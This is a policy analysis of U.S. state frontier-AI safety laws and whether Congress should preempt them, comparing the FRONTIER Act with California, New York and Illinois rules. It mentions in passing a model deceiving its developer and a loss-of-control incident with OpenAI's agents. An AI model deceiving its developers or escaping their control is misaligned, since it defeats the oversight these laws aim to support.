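A compact does not bind states that stay out, and members may be able to leave. In 2023, the Supreme Court let New Jersey withdraw from a compact with New York over policing the port, because the agreement did not forbid it. The Constitution requires Congress to consent to compacts, but the Court has applied that requirement only to those that would increase state power at the federal government's expense. An administration opposed to state AI laws might challenge a joint AI regulator on that ground, and Congress could preempt the compact's rules in any case.

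In September 2026, Narayan proposed sharing safety reports through financial regulators' existing platform, a much more modest step that would need no new statute in New York. He was responding to the danger that frontier models may cause harm inside a company before the public sees them, as in the attack on Hugging Face. If an Illinois official learned from a report shared by New York that a model had deceived its developer, the official could ask the company why it had not sent Illinois a report.

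States could share information through the platform, but developers would still have to file in each state, and no state would have to accept another's view of what counts as an incident. New York might also do most of the sharing, because its sharing clause is the broadest of the three. Illinois's clause covers only incident reports and lists only the federal government and in-state recipients. California's has similar limits. Illinois and California would probably need new legislation to send New York as much as they received from it.

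Sharing reports with other states could also make them public. New York's exemption from public records requests binds New York's agencies, but a report sent to another state would be subject to that state's records law. Illinois exempts incident reports submitted to its agency or attorney general, but that wording most naturally covers reports from developers and members of the public, not copies from another government. States without a frontier AI law may have no specific exemption. DFS could require a written confidentiality agreement before sharing a report, but an agreement between agencies generally cannot override a state's public records statute.

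## Whether coordinated state laws weaken the case for preemption

Supporters of preemption usually start from the patchwork of state laws, but a patchwork alone does not show that Congress should override it. The full argument has three premises:

1. Differences between state laws are costly.
2. The states cannot remove those differences themselves.
3. A federal rule would remove them and do less harm than good.

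If all three claims are true, Congress should preempt state laws. New York's rewrite is mainly evidence against the claim that states cannot fix the problem. Legislators there, and later in Illinois, adopted California's definitions without an order from any court or federal agency.

The claim is still partly true. The states have aligned which models their laws cover and what companies must publish, where differences would have cost developers the most. But they have not created a single place to file, and Illinois requires an audit that the other two states don't.

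Alignment also reduces how much money preemption could save developers. In the earlier illustration, filing costs $50,000 a year in each state, and each set of documents costs $1 million. Replacing three aligned state laws with one equivalent federal law would save a developer $100,000 a year. If each state required its own set of documents, one federal law would save about $2 million. On these figures, alignment removes around 95% of the savings.

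A defender of preemption could answer that states cooperate only because they fear a federal override, though there is little evidence for this beyond timing. Hochul sent her redline after months of debate in Congress and two days before Trump signed his executive order, but industry lobbyists were asking for uniform state bills anyway. If the fear did matter, it would give Congress a reason to keep threatening an override, but not necessarily to pass one.

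### The case for leaving aligned laws alone

Three large states now require nearly the same disclosures, and developers publish them online. That comes close to a national standard, so Congress would gain little uniformity by overriding the states.

Complying with the standard also takes little extra work, because it resembles what leading companies were already doing. CSIS cites a 2025 study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that compared several companies' public safety frameworks with the European Union's code of practice and found substantial agreement. CSIS also compared the code with the state laws and found that their provisions closely match.

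Opponents of the state laws can use the same fact to argue that the public would lose little from preemption, since companies would publish their frameworks anyway. But voluntary practice was uneven. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which CSIS also cites, found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. SaferAI gave the best company 34% for the maturity of its risk management. Both organizations want companies to do more, and their ratings don't show that SB 53 has improved anything, but they do suggest that Congress could not count on every developer to keep up its disclosures without a law.

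A company can also drop a voluntary promise whenever it becomes inconvenient, whereas the state laws make a large developer's published framework enforceable.

### Arguments that survive identical laws

Suppose all fifty states enacted SB 53 word for word. Three arguments for a federal rule would remain.

No state could guarantee that the laws would stay identical, because a legislature cannot bind its successors or another state's legislature. Illinois's audit requirement and New York's pending audit bill show how soon states can add new provisions. Congress cannot bind its successors either, but a single federal law would set one standard, and federal laws are hard to amend. That stability helps companies plan, but it would also make mistakes hard to correct. For example, Congress could write the 10^26 threshold into federal law just as leading developers are producing some of their best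 models below it.

Coordinated state laws would also still let voters in a few states choose the rules for everyone. Thierer, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, told Congress that Sacramento and Albany should not dictate AI policy for the whole country. But that objection supports any decision by Congress, including a minimum standard that states could exceed, since Texans, for example, would have had a say through their representatives. Someone who wants Congress to forbid stricter state laws needs a further reason.

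Frazier's reason is the cost of training a separate model for each set of state rules. In a post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, he calls training even two versions "a billion dollar undertaking". But neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a second version.

The last argument concerns national security. Federal agencies hold classified information about weapons and foreign adversaries, and have powers that states lack. According to CSIS, the federal testing center CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic to evaluate models before public release. On 12 June 2026, the federal government used export controls to block non-U.S. citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025) concluded that the case for federal regulation was strongest in model development, where the federal government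 was building "unique expertise".

National security is a strong argument for federal testing but a weaker one for preemption. The June directive was issued while SB 53 was in force, and the state law did not obstruct it. Congress would have a security reason to remove state disclosure rules only if they interfered with federal security work.

Coordinated state laws might still interfere with security work when a developer releases a model in secret. Under these laws, a company that gives a new frontier model to a few outside users for security work has deployed it and must publish a transparency report. The company can redact the report, but publishing it still reveals that the model exists. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the company postpone publication if it first sent the report to the Commerce Department. States could copy that exception, although no state could judge the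 security claim as well as a federal agency.

The Carnegie analysis did not favor sweeping preemption. It named transparency as another possible starting point for Congress, but said that state experiments might be valuable in the near term.

### What companies, officials and scholars have asked for

Hochul treated alignment with California as a substitute for a federal law that did not exist. Tech:NYC welcomed the reduced differences between state laws, but it could still support a federal law.

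The developers treat state alignment as a route to a federal law. OpenAI described SB 53 that way, and in April 2026 it still considered the federal government well placed to lead. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said that it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that AI would keep advancing before Washington reached a consensus. It had earlier offered legislators a transparency framework that it said "could be applied at the federal, state, or international level" (quoted by CSIS).

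So the companies with the most to gain from uniformity have not concluded that alignment makes a federal law unnecessary. They may value the permanence of a federal rule, or hope for a lighter one. Their support for the Illinois law, which added an audit requirement, suggests that they want more than lighter duties.

The White House wants preemption whether or not states align their laws. Its recommendations of 20 March 2026 repeated the executive order's call for a light national standard, Broadband Breakfast reports, and CSIS says they would cover existing and future state laws. One of their seven headings refers to "preempting cumbersome state AI laws". The heading doesn't define "cumbersome", so a defender of SB 53 could argue that a disclosure law doesn't qualify. The privacy group EPIC called the recommendations "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

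Not all think tanks that approve of the state rules say whether states or Congress should make them. AEI supports mandated transparency because AI changes quickly, a reason that applies equally to state and federal law. CSIS calls the state laws a "strategic asset" that Washington could use to build a national framework, and sees them as a possible blueprint for a law that would preempt the states. The same study also says state disclosure rules would complement federal oversight. State rules can serve both roles only if Congress leaves some of them in place.

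### A text for Congress to adopt

CSIS's view suggests a third possibility, that alignment makes preemption less necessary but easier to do well. Congress could adopt a standard that companies already know how to comply with, and people in the three states would lose less if the federal law kept the provisions of their state laws. Two federal proposals from 2026 show how this could work.

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft covered far more than frontier safety. It would also write existing federal AI programs into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt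 state laws for 3 years* (2026). CSIS found that the draft's part on frontier models used the same main elements as the state laws.

The draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, as GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) explains. The preemption would have covered SB 53, the RAISE Act, and state rules on AI development unrelated to catastrophic risk.

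Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors, including Trahan. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reports that the sponsors drew it from the June draft. Their summary listed avoiding a patchwork of state laws as one of the bill's aims, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The table compares the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) with its closest state sources.

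| Provision | FRONTIER Act | Closest source |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | All three states |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | All three states |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | New York and Illinois |
| Registration | Names of owners, on New York's 5% and 50% tests | New York |
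| Audit | Every year, on compliance with the framework | Illinois |
| Large developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over three years | None, though New York's June text also used spending |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable even if nobody is hurt | New York's June text, in a narrower form |
| Stopping a dangerous model | Commerce Secretary can issue an emergency order | None |
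| Whistleblowers | No protections | None |

The drafters took the shared definitions from California but also used provisions that New York and Illinois had added. The June draft gave developers 15 days to report incidents, as California does, but the July bill adopted the 72 hours used by New York and Illinois. Congress therefore benefited from the states' differences as well as their alignment, because the differences gave it tested wording to choose from. If the 2025 moratorium had become law, California could not have enforced SB 53, and the House would have had much less state law to copy from.

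The bill is stricter than any of the state laws in several ways. A developer would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if it caused no injury and involved no deception. That requirement would probably have covered OpenAI's agents in July if the models involved were above the threshold. The largest developers would also have to hire a federally licensed organization to judge at least every six months whether their precautions were adequate, whereas an Illinois auditor only checks whether a company followed its own framework.

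The bill also closes a gap in the state laws by applying penalties to smaller frontier developers. Each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. A large developer that published its framework 30 days late could owe up to $30 million.

### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or disclosures about catastrophic risk. That covers the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. It would probably block New York's register too, because the section on audits refers to state registration requirements.

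The word "new" makes the clause ambiguous. It could refer only to duties that states create after the federal law passes, in which case the three existing laws would survive. The sponsors don't appear to intend this, since their summary lists all three among the laws the bill would displace. But a court starts with the text of a statute, and a state attorney general would have a serious argument for that reading.

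SB 53's whistleblower rules would probably survive, because protecting employees from retaliation is not one of the three areas. Generally applicable laws, such as the unfair competition and nuisance laws under which California sued OpenAI, would probably survive too. State attorneys general could choose to receive federal incident reports and sue under the federal act. But if the U.S. attorney general sued over the same violations, a court would have to pause the state's case. A federal administration that wanted a mild settlement could therefore take over the litigation.

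The bill's biggest weakness as a replacement is its timing. Because it sets no later start date for preemption, state duties would end when the president signed it, but several federal duties would begin later. If that happened on 1 March 2027, the Commerce Department would have until 28 August to set up a channel for incident reports, and large developers would not have to publish a federal framework until 1 March 2028. For up to a year, there might be no law requiring a framework. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that keeps each state duty in force until the matching federal one begins.

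Some companies would lose duties permanently. A developer with $600 million in yearly revenue that spent $250 million a year on AI development would be a large developer in all three states. But its three-year spending of $750 million would fall below the federal threshold, so it would no longer have to publish a framework or undergo an audit. A lab with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending over the same period would be a large developer under the federal act but not under the state laws.

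The bill also makes the compute threshold harder to correct, because the Commerce Department could raise it by regulation but not lower it. If developers kept producing leading models with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. States might not be able to require incident reports for these models, because section 9 bars such state rules for any "AI model", whatever its size. They would have a better chance of requiring risk disclosures for them, since the bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models.

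The bill does not make preemption depend on the federal duties staying in force. If a court struck down the federal disclosure rules under the First Amendment but left section 9 intact, states would still be barred from restoring their own, even though no federal disclosure rules remained in force.

### Where the bills stand

Congress has passed neither proposal. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). One of them, which appears to be the FRONTIER Act, would require transparency, incident reporting and outside audits from developers of advanced AI. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

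The next version may preempt less, because Trahan now wants a federal floor instead of a ceiling. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and that the elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that a bill must also survive a possible presidential veto. The president wants preemption and light rules, while Trahan wants to protect stronger state rules. The text the state laws share makes it easier for the two to agree on what developers must disclose, but not on whether states may require more.

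### Federal agencies and the two laws since the 2025 order

Broadband Breakfast's late-November review of the year describes federal actions that mostly concerned Colorado's act or state AI laws in general. It mentions no federal suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, although lawyers at Skadden had thought a suit against New York's law was likely.

The Federal Trade Commission's theory of implied preemption would be hard to apply to either law. The commission's proposed statement would treat a law like Colorado's as preempted to the extent that it "conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". There is no federal scheme for frontier safety disclosures, so a court would have to find one that SB 53 could conflict with. The Justice Department could still argue that compelled disclosure violates the First Amendment, as the executive order suggests.

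Colorado's act was an easier target partly because few states had followed it. Alignment may have given SB 53 and the RAISE Act some protection, since a suit against one would in effect challenge the laws of three states. But Colorado's act also imposed broader duties on more companies, and that difference alone could explain why the government chose to challenge it.

### Applying the argument to each form of preemption

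Alignment most weakens the case for banning state laws without a federal replacement. Under the illustrative figures above, banning the three laws would save a developer little more in filing costs than a matching federal law would, and most of the further savings would come from ending the disclosures themselves. National security doesn't strengthen the case for a ban, because a ban gives federal agencies no new information or powers. Critics can still object that a few states govern everyone, but a ban would resolve that by leaving no government in charge of these risks.

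Congress has banned state rules without replacing them before. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 preempted state laws on airlines' "rates, routes, or services" while reducing federal regulation of the same things, as LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, explains. Congress expected competition to serve passengers better than regulators had. LawAI says the 2025 moratorium was far broader, more like banning every state law that regulates airplanes. The reasoning also transfers poorly to catastrophic risk, because airline passengers can choose a cheaper ticket, while people killed in an attack that a model made possible may never have been the developer's customers.

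Alignment both weakens and strengthens the case for a federal ceiling. It makes a ceiling less urgent, because three states already accept most of the same documents, but it also reduces what people would lose under one, because Congress can write those documents into federal law. The case then depends on what states are likely to do next. A ceiling would prevent little cost if states kept the shared definitions and added only an occasional audit, but much more if Michigan enacted its different definitions and other states followed.

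A federal ceiling would also need to match the state duties, take effect when they ended and let regulators lower the compute threshold as well as raise it. The FRONTIER Act does well on the duties but fails on timing and the threshold. The June draft's three-year limit would have been a useful safeguard because Congress would have had to reconsider whether the states could manage without a ceiling. The July bill covers fewer subjects but has no end date.

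A federal floor would guarantee a minimum standard in every state and let federal officials enforce it. States could still go beyond that minimum in different ways, so the case for a floor barely depends on differences between state laws, and aligning those laws leaves it largely intact. Alignment also makes a floor easier to introduce, because the largest developers already do much of what it would require.

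A federal floor could also remove some duplication through the states' equivalence clauses. If Congress enacted the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules without section 9, California and New York could probably designate them under those clauses, since the bill's 72-hour deadline runs from a reasonable belief and its list of incidents is broader than theirs. Illinois might not be able to, because its clause requires a federal audit that covers incident reporting, and the bill's audit covers only the framework.

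Deciding which state laws are more protective would be the hard part. A 72-hour federal floor would clearly preempt California's 15-day reporting deadline. New York's law also sets a 72-hour deadline but requires a report of stolen weights only if someone is hurt, so its reporting rule would be weaker than the federal one. Its requirement for a detailed framework could be stronger. If a court compared the laws as a whole, either all of New York's law or none of it might be preempted, while a comparison of each duty would leave developers with a mixture of state and federal rules. Congress would need to specify which comparison it wanted and who would make it.
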